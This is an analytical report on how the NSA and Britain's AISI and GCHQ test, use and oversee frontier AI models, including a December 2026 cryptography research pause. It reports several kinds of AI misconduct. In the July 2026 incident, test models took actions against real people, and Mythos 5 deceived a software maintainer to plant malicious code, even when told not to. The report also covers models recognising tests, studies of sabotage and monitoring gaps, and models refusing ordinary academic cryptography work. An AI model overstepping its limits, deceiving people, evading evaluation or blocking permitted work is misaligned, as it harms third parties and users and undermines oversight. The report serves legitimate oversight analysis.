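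Anthropic could not have remotely paused a copy of the model on an isolated government network, so the interruption means either that some of the NSA's analysts were using a service that Anthropic controlled or that they had their own copy and stopped using it for legal or contractual reasons. Both explanations fit an unnamed official's statement that the agency's red teams, which attack American systems to find their weak points, had been authorised to use Mythos only through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The administration lifted the restrictions about two weeks after imposing them, and Defense One later described the NSA's loss of access as temporary.

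Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was the only named person to describe results. He said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified ..." within hours. The remark led people online to speculate that the newest AI systems threatened computer security far more than anyone had realised. An official then told the *Economist*'s defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was a red-team exercise on internal networks. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) also cites an official who said no outsider had broken in. So there is reasonable evidence that Mythos found real flaws in classified systems, but how many systems, how serious the flaws were and how much the human testers helped are still secret.

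*U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a *New York Times* article carried in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, reported that by August the NSA was using versions of Mythos on what officials called an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the defences of American military networks and looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. One recently departed official said that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament". Meanwhile, the Pentagon insisted that its ban on Anthropic was absolute and said it had replaced Claude for Government on nearly all the military systems that had used it.

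There is a case for holding both positions, although they look contradictory. Some defence officials complained that Anthropic might not be there when the military needed it, and an interrupted experiment does less harm than a targeting system that stops working during a war. The June memorandum also allows exceptions of up to a year for testing and for urgent operational needs, and these might cover Mythos. No official has publicly said that the NSA has such an exception. If it has one, the memorandum requires a written report to two White House advisers but not to Congress.

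Kosiba confirmed hardly any of this when he spoke in August, and did not say which models the NSA used.

### What a developer loses sight of

When customers use a model through its developer's own service, the developer can watch for misuse and for new kinds of misbehaviour by the model, and change the model or its filters in response. When the model runs on a classified network, the developer normally gets no records of its use. The NSA has a strong reason to withhold them, because a log of its requests to Mythos would reveal its targets and the flaws it meant to use against them, and any foreign intelligence service would want to steal it. How much Anthropic can see is not public. Its engineers inside the agency may see a good deal, but they can't discuss secret work with colleagues who lack clearances.

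The missing records matter most for rare failures. Suppose a model attacks an off-limits computer once in every 10,000 hacking sessions. The chance that it happens at least once is

- 1 − 0.9999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 26 per cent if the developer tries 3,000 sessions before release
- 1 − 0.9999<sup>50,000</sup> ≈ 99 per cent if an agency then runs 50,000.

The agency would expect about five such attacks. The developer would probably have seen none and might keep selling the model to banks and hospitals, believing that it never does this.

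Refusals are another difficulty, because a model that refused to break into a foreign ministry's network would be of little use to the NSA's hackers. It is unclear from the reports whether Anthropic's engineers changed what Mythos refuses. If they retrained it to do so, they may have changed other behaviour as well, because a model has no separate part for refusals that engineers can cleanly remove. Somebody would then have to test the retrained model from the beginning.

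For a public model, the developer usually reports such tests in a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, safeguards and alignment. Nobody has published one for the NSA's version of Mythos. The public card is still a fair guide if the agency runs the same weights with different instructions, but not if it has retrained them. Other agencies may need to know whether it has. Under the June memorandum, the NSA and several departments must start exchanging models across their secure networks, so an adapted model could reach people who had no part in testing it.

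Misbehaviour is also harder to recognise in offensive work. In October 2026 the NSA joined NIST, CISA and others in advising organisations on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant real-world actions that its user did not intend. The agencies' examples are unsanctioned activity on a network, moving sensitive data out, and breaking into systems through flaws. A bank's software can raise an alarm whenever an agent does any of these, but the NSA's hackers do all three as part of their job. Suppose an operator tells a model to get into one ministry's mail server, and the model gets there by first breaking into a hospital that shares the same internet provider. The operator receives the right e-mails, and only someone who compares every machine the model touched with the list of permitted targets will notice the hospital.

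The guidance offers ten sensible practices for preparing for, containing and reporting such incidents. The NSA urges every organisation that uses AI to adopt them, including those that protect secret military systems. The announcement does not say whether the NSA follows the practices when it uses models against foreign networks, or who it would report incidents to.

The NSA could give developers some of the lost information without exposing any operation. For example, it could tell Anthropic that Mythos left its permitted targets in five of 50,000 sessions, and describe the circumstances in general terms, without naming a country or a flaw. Hegseth's comparison with Raytheon supports this, because the military has good reason to tell a missile maker when a missile goes off course, even if it may not let the maker choose targets.

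### Human checks and outside oversight

In response to worries about the NSA's use of AI, Kosiba said a human would always "double-, triple-check" what the models produce and how the agency uses it. He was talking about compliance with the law, above all the rules on surveillance. Such a check could catch an analyst who used Mythos on Americans' messages, but it is less likely to catch a model that achieves a lawful goal by forbidden means, unless the human reviews the model's steps as well as the result.

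Reading the steps takes a lot of people. If an agent issues 2,000 commands in an hour and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each, checking them takes about five and a half hours. For every hour that a hundred agents ran, about 70 reviewers would each need to work an eight-hour shift. An agency would have to read only a sample or have another model read the steps first, and then someone would have to check that model's work too. Kosiba did not explain how the NSA handles this.

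The agency also answers to an inspector general, who can investigate its programmes from within, and to the intelligence committees of Congress. Both can see classified information that outside researchers can't. But they usually check whether officials followed the law and spent money properly, and they can do much of this with documents and interviews. To find out whether a model pursues the aims it was given, they would need full transcripts, a copy of the adapted model to experiment on and specialists who know what to look for. None of the published accounts of Mythos at the NSA mentions an inspector general's review of the model's behaviour.

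The confusion over Warner's remark suggests how far the committees depend on what the agency tells them. The director briefed Warner personally, yet within days an official said Warner had got the main point wrong. Warner may have been mistaken, or the official may have been playing down an embarrassing result. A committee with its own technical staff and the test records could have settled the matter without having to ask the agency again.

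The June memorandum relies mainly on the chain of command. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, and EPIC complains that they get little guidance on how to ensure it. Horowitz supports holding named people responsible but warns that this works only if they respect the institutions that check them, and he urges Congress to continue its oversight. Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law and fund independent evaluation. Funding evaluators would probably do more about model behaviour than adding another reporting requirement, since overseers can already ask the NSA for reports but have few people who could recognise model misbehaviour in a transcript.

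An inspector general could start without a new law by drawing a random sample of Mythos sessions, having specialists from outside the programme compare each session with its permitted targets, and publishing only the number of sessions examined and the number in which the model went beyond those targets.

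## The December 2026 encryption findings and the request to pause research

In the second half of 2026, AI companies began to compete with the NSA at codebreaking, the agency's oldest job. Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies told the US government about them. According to several news reports, the NSA then asked the companies to stop looking for more.

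### What the companies found

Most secure connections still depend on the two problems that Cocks and Williamson used in the 1970s, factoring and discrete logarithms. Many now use a version of discrete logarithms based on elliptic curves, which Dual EC also used. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, so NIST has issued standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics. Governments planned to spend several years switching to it. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) reported in June that an executive order required the most important federal systems to replace their key exchange by the end of 2030 and their digital signatures by the end of 2031.

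AI running on ordinary computers then became a threat to encryption too. VandeHei reported on 6 December that AI companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

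On 2 December, the NSA publicly urged everyone who runs national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks, to speed up the switch immediately. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) notes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data. If a foreign agency records an embassy's diplomatic cable in 2026 and learns to decrypt it in 2032, changing the embassy's encryption in 2030 will not protect that cable. Within a day, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call.

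Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their part in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

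Two people familiar with the findings told the *Financial Times* that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version of RSA that protects many websites and banks (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Britain's NCSC, which the NSA had briefed, told the newspaper that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). On 7 December the *New York Times* identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern (Grubbs, 2026, *Un cri de cœur chiffré*).

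An encryption system can have a real weakness that still takes too long to exploit. Breaking a typical 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps by the standard method. Suppose a model found a method that needs only 2<sup>100</sup> steps, making it about 270 million times faster. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If a second discovery of the same size cut the work to 2<sup>72</sup> steps, the same computer would finish in about 80 minutes. This example is hypothetical, but it shows how the companies could truthfully deny any immediate threat while hurrying to replace their own systems.

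Withholding the names of the algorithms caused problems. Rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken RSA, and the price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell below $52,000. Operators with hundreds of systems to replace could not tell which to do first. In the government's defence, the remedy is the same whichever algorithm is weak, and naming it would have shown attackers where to look.

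Because the companies also withheld the dates, outsiders can't tell how long the government knew before it issued its warning. VandeHei reports that the NSA's warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. That is much better than its handling of EternalBlue, which it kept secret for more than five years. But the NSA had found the EternalBlue flaw itself, whereas this time at least two companies already knew about the weaknesses, so the agency could not count on keeping them secret.

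### The separate papers on lattices

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, and many people confused them with the secret findings. The companies say the papers are unrelated to the findings.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the lattices used in cryptography have hundreds of dimensions. To break a lattice cipher, an attacker typically has to find the grid point closest to a given spot. This is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a practical way to do it in hundreds. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices with a repeating structure, which keeps the keys short but might also help an attacker.

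Anthropic's papers describe a way for a quantum computer to exploit that structure. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, writes that the attack would need quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten systems now in use. Shafi Goldwasser is an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She adds that the papers do not improve the known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice cryptography or weaken lattices without the repeating structure.

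The published papers therefore concern the new standards everyone is moving to, while the secret findings concern older methods that everyone is supposed to stop using. Anthropic may have felt free to publish the papers because nobody can carry out the attack today. Publication also let outside mathematicians check the new standards before most of the world depends on them.

### The reports of a pause

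The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in recent weeks to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary, the NSA also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Grubbs credits the *Financial Times* with a similar report on 4 December. VandeHei's article two days later attributed the request to the Trump administration and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

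Reuters reported the same day that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Its article, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed people. Google's work had effectively stopped in November, and one of the two people said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

OpenAI may have had reasons of its own. Faisal summarises a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November not to apply its models to mathematics that might defeat encryption. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The dates are also hard to reconcile, because October is rather early for a request made "in recent weeks". The NSA may have approached the companies at different times, or Anthropic may have stopped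 first and received the request later.

The two people also told Reuters that the NSA was considering three rules and had shown them to the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need a government clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit how far their customers could use AI to look for weaknesses in ciphers.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding.

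Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, writes that Reuters could not establish whether the curbs would become formal rules, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them. The government often requires contractors to hold clearances, but it has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers at the companies might have their own work classified and be forbidden to read it.

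The NSA replied on 8 December in a statement quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). It denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was working with the companies to defend them against foreign intelligence services, which "are actively targeting their models, research, and people", so that the companies could develop the technology "at full speed".

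DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. An agency could ask three companies to drop one subject and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general. The agency's statement comes closer to denying VandeHei's other claim, that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several without telling the public. But it does not mention any model, and VandeHei could not explain why officials kept this regulation hidden.

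Meanwhile, according to Faisal, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had spent recent months using AI to test cryptographic standards and was keeping the results secret. If both reports are right, the American search for weaknesses continues despite the pause, which has moved more of it to an agency that also breaks codes.

### Theft by China and the time a pause buys

Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. A new attack on a cipher is easier to steal than a model because the proof might fit in a few pages, and nobody can take it back after a spy has copied it.

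However, a pause protects only discoveries that nobody has made yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, points out in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026) that spies could still steal the models and use them to make the discoveries themselves. He estimates that the pause gains between a few months and a year or two. It also keeps defenders from knowing in advance what will break and when, and makes it harder for them to persuade others to prepare. Anthropic had already used up nearly two months by early December, and one of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind.

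Even a one-year pause would be too short for the switch, which federal agencies had planned to finish at the end of 2031, so it would help mainly if operators moved much faster. Mowshowitz would still accept a pause if the consequences of a break were bad enough. He expects that China would use a break quietly for spying, perhaps to steal the American companies' models, rather than visibly disrupt the internet.

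Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Mowshowitz disagrees and thinks governments can in practice largely stop this kind of mathematics. There is precedent for both views. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis from the public for about sixteen years, but researchers at Stanford and MIT found GCHQ's secret methods within a few years. The 2026 findings look more like GCHQ's because Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses within months, but they have not said whether the weaknesses were the same.

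### The case for continued testing

Goldwasser welcomes closer cooperation with national security agencies and accepts that companies should sometimes delay publication while defenders act. But she distinguishes being cautious about disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery. People can trust a cipher only if many experts have tried to break it and failed, and she doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries within one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

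Anthropic and OpenAI cited her with approval in their joint statement and added that early discovery gives defenders time to act. By then, if Reuters is right, both had stopped much of this research. The statement may have been a polite way to disagree with the NSA in public.

The best reply to Goldwasser is that an unpublished discovery may still get out. When people did this work, attacks on a good cipher usually improved over years, so users had time to switch to another. A model might get from the first small weakness to a working attack in weeks, and the attack would then be stored on the computers of a company that spies are trying to hack. This is a strong reason to do the research somewhere more secure, but a weaker reason to stop it, since models will keep getting better at mathematics whether or not anyone uses them to study ciphers.

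Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, also wants open research with responsible disclosure. He argues that limiting the search for weaknesses would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. He cites the Clipper chip, a government safeguard that turned out to be flawed, and Dual EC, which damaged confidence in official standards.

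There are two good objections to this argument. The government wanted a way into people's messages with Clipper, and the NSA probably did too with Dual EC, but in December 2026 the agency was urging people to adopt stronger encryption. Responsible disclosure also works best when one company can issue a patch within weeks. Nobody can patch a weakness in the mathematics of elliptic curves, so every bank, phone maker and government that uses them has to replace them.

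Castro's examples are more relevant to the proposed first look. The NSA would learn of each new weakness before the people who rely on the cipher, and could use it to read foreign traffic. A rule could limit how long the agency may wait before warning those users, or keep the findings from its codebreakers until it has warned them. The proposals Reuters described include neither measure. The prompt warning on 2 December suggests that the NSA's defensive staff can win arguments over when to warn users, but a company that reports the next weakness has no assurance that they will.

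Some industry leaders want the government to have even more control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast broadcast on 6 December that the government was right to decide how this work proceeds and "who sees what when". Two days later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed that breaking encryption with AI should be "off limits to private parties". He compared it to radiological technology, which hospitals and nuclear plants may use but ordinary people may not, according to the Associated Press report in KSL's *Anthropic restricts Claude's cryptography work as concerns mount over AI's rapid development*. But unlike radioactive sources, which inspectors can count, a capable model that somebody abroad is running on a mathematical problem is hard to detect. If private testing stops at home, companies will depend on the government to tell them when their encryption is weak.

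### Restrictions on the models

On 8 December Anthropic extended the limits to its customers. Its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* bans the use of Claude to develop new or better ways to break widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems it depends on. The ban covers attacks on today's algorithms, their post-quantum replacements and the design of secure communication protocols. Filters on Anthropic's strongest public models enforce the ban for all customers, including those in the company's Cyber Verification Program. It is not public whether the filters also apply to the version of Mythos that the NSA uses.

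Customers may still use Claude to add encryption to an app, look for bugs in cryptographic code and replace outdated ciphers. Anthropic expects the filters to affect fewer than 6 in every 100,000 sessions on its Opus model. But cryptography is a small field, and if cryptographers accounted for 10 in every 100,000 sessions, the filters could interrupt more than half of those sessions. Anthropic admits that the filters may block legitimate research, including the design of new ciphers and parts of number theory and of complexity theory, the study of how much computation is needed to solve a problem.

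This overlap is hard to avoid because, as Altman also said on the podcast, researchers have to look for attacks to design an algorithm that resists them, and what they find may also work on older algorithms. The ban on attacking post-quantum ciphers is the most awkward part, because it prevents outside researchers from using Claude for work like Anthropic's own lattice papers just as the NSA is telling everyone to adopt those ciphers quickly.

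Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, calls the concerns behind these limits legitimate but thinks the limits could be catastrophic for public research. He fears the limits could let the NSA achieve "the strangulation of independent, and especially academic, research in cryptography", which he says the agency has sought at various times for fifty years. Colleagues had told him that leading models were refusing ordinary academic tasks they would have helped with weeks earlier.

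Grubbs concedes that the first effects will look trivial, because academics can go back to pen and paper. In the longer run he expects some American cryptographers to move to Europe and others to join AI companies, where their work would become secret in practice. Talented foreign students would study elsewhere. Large companies such as Google and Oracle would probably negotiate exceptions, while start-ups and independent researchers would not. He also worries that engineers will lose the models' help in identifying which systems the new weaknesses affect and designing replacements.

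The strongest answer to Grubbs is that professors may still study cryptography and publish what they like, and they can use other companies' models or open-weight ones they run themselves. Much of the work of replacing old ciphers is installing published standards, which Anthropic still allows. Grubbs's evidence of refusals is anecdotal, and there is no public evidence that the NSA wants to weaken universities. Anthropic also cannot reliably tell a professor's question from a foreign codebreaker's when both ask for the same proof.

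But Grubbs doesn't need to show bad intent. If models can do in hours what takes a mathematician months, people without access to them will fall behind, even if the law leaves them free to publish. Anthropic could reduce the damage by letting vetted cryptographers work without the filters. A spy might pass the vetting, and foreign researchers might find it harder to, but an academic's publication record is fairly easy to check.

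Researchers were in a stronger position under the voluntary system of 1981, because the NSA asked only to see finished papers and researchers could publish them against its advice. Now a few companies control the AI models that researchers use, so they can restrict work before it produces a result. If Claude blocks a cryptographer's request by mistake, the cryptographer can report it to Anthropic, but the company has announced no outside body to hear the complaint. Anthropic's filters also affect far more people than the 1981 system did, because they apply to its customers worldwide. Anthropic's admission about number theory supports George Davida's old objection that nobody could restrict applied cryptography without also restricting basic research.

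## Britain's AI Security Institute and GCHQ

In Britain, the civilian AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models and publishes much of what it finds, with advice from GCHQ. Unlike the NSA, GCHQ has no publicly known power to label models or help decide who gets them first. AISI has had ties to GCHQ since before it became an institute. It can test unreleased models only if their developers agree.

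### From taskforce to institute

Britain's science ministry had one AI researcher in June 2023, according to AISI (2024). That summer the government launched the Foundation Model Taskforce, which it soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Eleven weeks after the launch, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, joined the taskforce's advisory board alongside the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, BusinessCloud reported.

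The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November, according to the government's biography of Nate Burnikell, an official who worked for both. In the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government assigned the institute to study both safety and security. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, four months before the American institute also dropped "Safety" from its name.

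### GCHQ's links with AISI

In autumn 2025 GCHQ's chief AI officer, Adam Beaumont, became AISI's interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted closer partnerships between AISI and the intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw the appointment as a step towards security and defence and away from safety. Beaumont told Transformer that he wanted AISI to become "a lasting authority on AI security". He stayed for about a year. In August 2026, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that he was returning to GCHQ and that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up AISI, would replace him. It is unclear how many less senior people have moved between GCHQ and AISI.

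AISI has also published joint work with the NCSC on using AI for cyber defence and on how outsiders should report weaknesses in AI safeguards. In October 2026 both put their names to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

GCHQ, the NCSC and AISI are partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced at a NATO conference on 25 November 2024, according to LASR (2024). The University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research* lists universities, government departments and a company, Plexal, among the other partners. The laboratory started with £8.22 million of public money and invited companies to add more. Security World Market's *UK aims to stay one step ahead* quotes the minister who announced it as saying that AI could improve cyber defence and help intelligence agencies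 collect and analyse intelligence, so GCHQ has an interest in the laboratory's research for both purposes. A news article, *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*, remarked that AISI seemed to do much of the same work.

AISI has argued that a state-backed tester can use national security information that private testers lack. Suppose GCHQ has watched a foreign group break into power companies through their billing systems. It could suggest that AISI build a test network with that weakness, and AISI could publish how often models broke in without revealing where the idea came from. The public does not know how often intelligence shapes AISI's tests in this way.

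### A hacking test and an alignment test

AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview soon after the company announced it on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to retrieve hidden strings, and it succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

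The second was a simulated attack on a company's network called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos could not finish another simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached that equipment. AISI cautioned that the simulations had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results do not show that Mythos could break into a well-defended company.

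A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, as Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported. Because AISI gave the number of attempts, anyone can check how much the rise from three to six means. The two versions succeeded nine times in 20 attempts. If they were equally good, the newer one would still get six or more of those nine successes about 18 per cent of the time:

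(25,200 + 5,400 + 450 + 10) ÷ 167,960 ≈ 0.18

The denominator counts the ways to place nine successes among 20 attempts, and the numerator counts those that give the newer version at least six. The rise alone is therefore weak evidence of improvement, and the first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence.

In its April post, AISI left out the tasks and the full records of what Mythos did, and gave no reason. If these were public, developers could train future models on the tasks, and the records might help an attacker.

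AISI's alignment work is harder to do and to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether three Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5 would sabotage AI safety research. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, with tasks such as choosing a monitoring system or preparing training data for another model. In some versions, the research was on the model itself, which gave it a possible motive to do the work badly. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated the users and the results of the commands that the tested model ran.

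The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some sessions, but every flagged session a human checked was a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused tasks openly, especially research that would reduce a model's autonomy.

Souly and colleagues also measured how often the models mentioned that they might be in a test. Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 per cent of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. When the simulation used ordinary programming tasks, models could barely tell it from AISI's real use of Claude. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The sabotage scenarios looked more like tests to the models. The researchers acknowledged that they might miss a model that sabotaged research only when it was confident it would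 go unnoticed.

The researchers could read the Anthropic models' full written reasoning, but not GPT-5's. They could not have seen a thought about sabotage that never appeared in GPT-5's answers. This gap came from the terms of AISI's access to the model, not from national secrecy.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking test 122 times across seven models. It gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to see the most they could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the models went beyond the test in ten runs and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer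 refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned of it | How |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | AISI's security team and the staff running the test | An alert about unusual data leaving a test machine |
| By 4 August | GitHub (the site that hosted the project), users the models had contacted, and other affected parties | Notice from AISI |
| 4 August | The public | A summary and a technical report of 35 pages |
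| 23 October | The public | Separate analyses by AISI and Anthropic of the model's behaviour |

The actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them three days later and stopped the test within an hour. It disclosed the incident a week later. AISI's account omits when it told Anthropic and OpenAI, and whether it told GCHQ before the public. Both companies had statements ready on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

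AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access as models became more capable, had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, and had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to treat the task as having no legitimate solution, but Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests by the time Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

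AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had attacked real people because it mistook them for part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue in a sealed simulation, and separately asked it whether an attack would be harmful. With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. But it attacked in every observed run, even with 16 pieces added. When the researchers also inserted an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

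This is strong evidence that Mythos 5's answers to questions about its conduct are a poor guide to how it behaves. Most of the other models in the experiment showed a similar gap. The researchers suspect that Mythos 5's alignment training worked better for answering questions than for long, difficult tasks, but they could not check this because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained it.

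AISI and Anthropic agreed that only a few researchers at each organisation would see the complete transcripts. A larger group could see redacted versions. The published excerpts leave out the names of the people and projects involved and the codename of the test network. These omissions protect the people the model targeted, and readers lose little information. AISI also agreed to give the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review.

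Newer Anthropic models attacked less often in these experiments. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is better training or the newer models recognising that someone is testing them. Järviniemi and colleagues think this recognition may explain part of the improvement in Opus 5.5. AISI and Anthropic both had the transcripts and published on the same day, so readers can compare their arguments.

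### Access without legal powers

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute highly effective and credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but warns that its reliance on developers' goodwill is under threat. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of mandatory incident reporting. In October the government had announced changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*), but the committee evidently thought these gaps remained.

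Voluntary access can go deeper than access required by law. Anthropic gave AISI an unreleased model and full written reasoning, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let AISI switch off their filters. A company that supplied a model only because the law required it might offer the bare minimum and argue about the rest. But when access is voluntary, a company with something to hide can decline, and companies that cooperate can withdraw if they dislike what AISI publishes.

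This may already affect what readers learn. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* noted that AISI had published only two detailed evaluations of named models and had tested 22 others without naming them. People had made 1.8 million attempts to bypass the safeguards of those 22 and had succeeded against every model, but customers could not learn which company's safeguards were weakest. The incident report is evidence to the contrary, since AISI named both companies and Anthropic continued to work with AISI. However, AISI was also reporting its own mistakes, so it could hardly have blamed the models without naming them.

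Because AISI is part of the government, ministers could also tell it to stop publishing, as American officials told CAISI in June 2026. There is no public sign that ministers have done so. A legal duty to publish, with exceptions for material that would help attackers, would make such an order harder to give quietly. Parliament could combine this duty with a right for AISI to test models before release, which would leave companies less able to punish it for unfavourable findings.

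Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. If AISI became a regulator, developers might tell it less. Parliament could reduce this risk by giving another body the power to demand models while AISI continues to test them.

### Security and other risks

Hersey's worry that security would push out safety has some support in AISI's list of publications. The last listed post on how AI influences people is dated 8 June 2026. Most posts from then until late October are about hacking, AI agents, biology or testing methods. But the July incident probably took up many researchers' time, and less than five months is a short period to judge from.

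The same list shows that AISI kept studying other subjects after it changed its name and Beaumont arrived. In December 2025 it published a large study in *Science* of political persuasion by chatbots. In February 2026 it reported on how AI affects productivity at work and announced grants for 60 alignment projects under a £27 million programme. The sabotage study appeared in April.

Safety and security are also harder to separate than the argument over the name suggests. The July incident began as a hacking test and produced some of AISI's most informative evidence on alignment. But a body that looks mainly for threats to national security may still neglect harms that build up slowly and that hacking tests are unlikely to reveal, such as bad medical advice or emotional dependence on chatbots.

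### What GCHQ does itself

Little is public about GCHQ's own testing of AI models. *Adam Beaumont*, the government's biography of AISI's former interim director, says he oversaw work at GCHQ to understand threats from AI and speed up its adoption across the intelligence community, and that he has led an AI research laboratory. GCHQ presumably tests models before adopting them, but the public does not know which models it has tested, how it tested them, or whether any misbehaved. It is also unclear whether AISI sees GCHQ's results, or whether GCHQ gets fuller versions of AISI's results than the public does.

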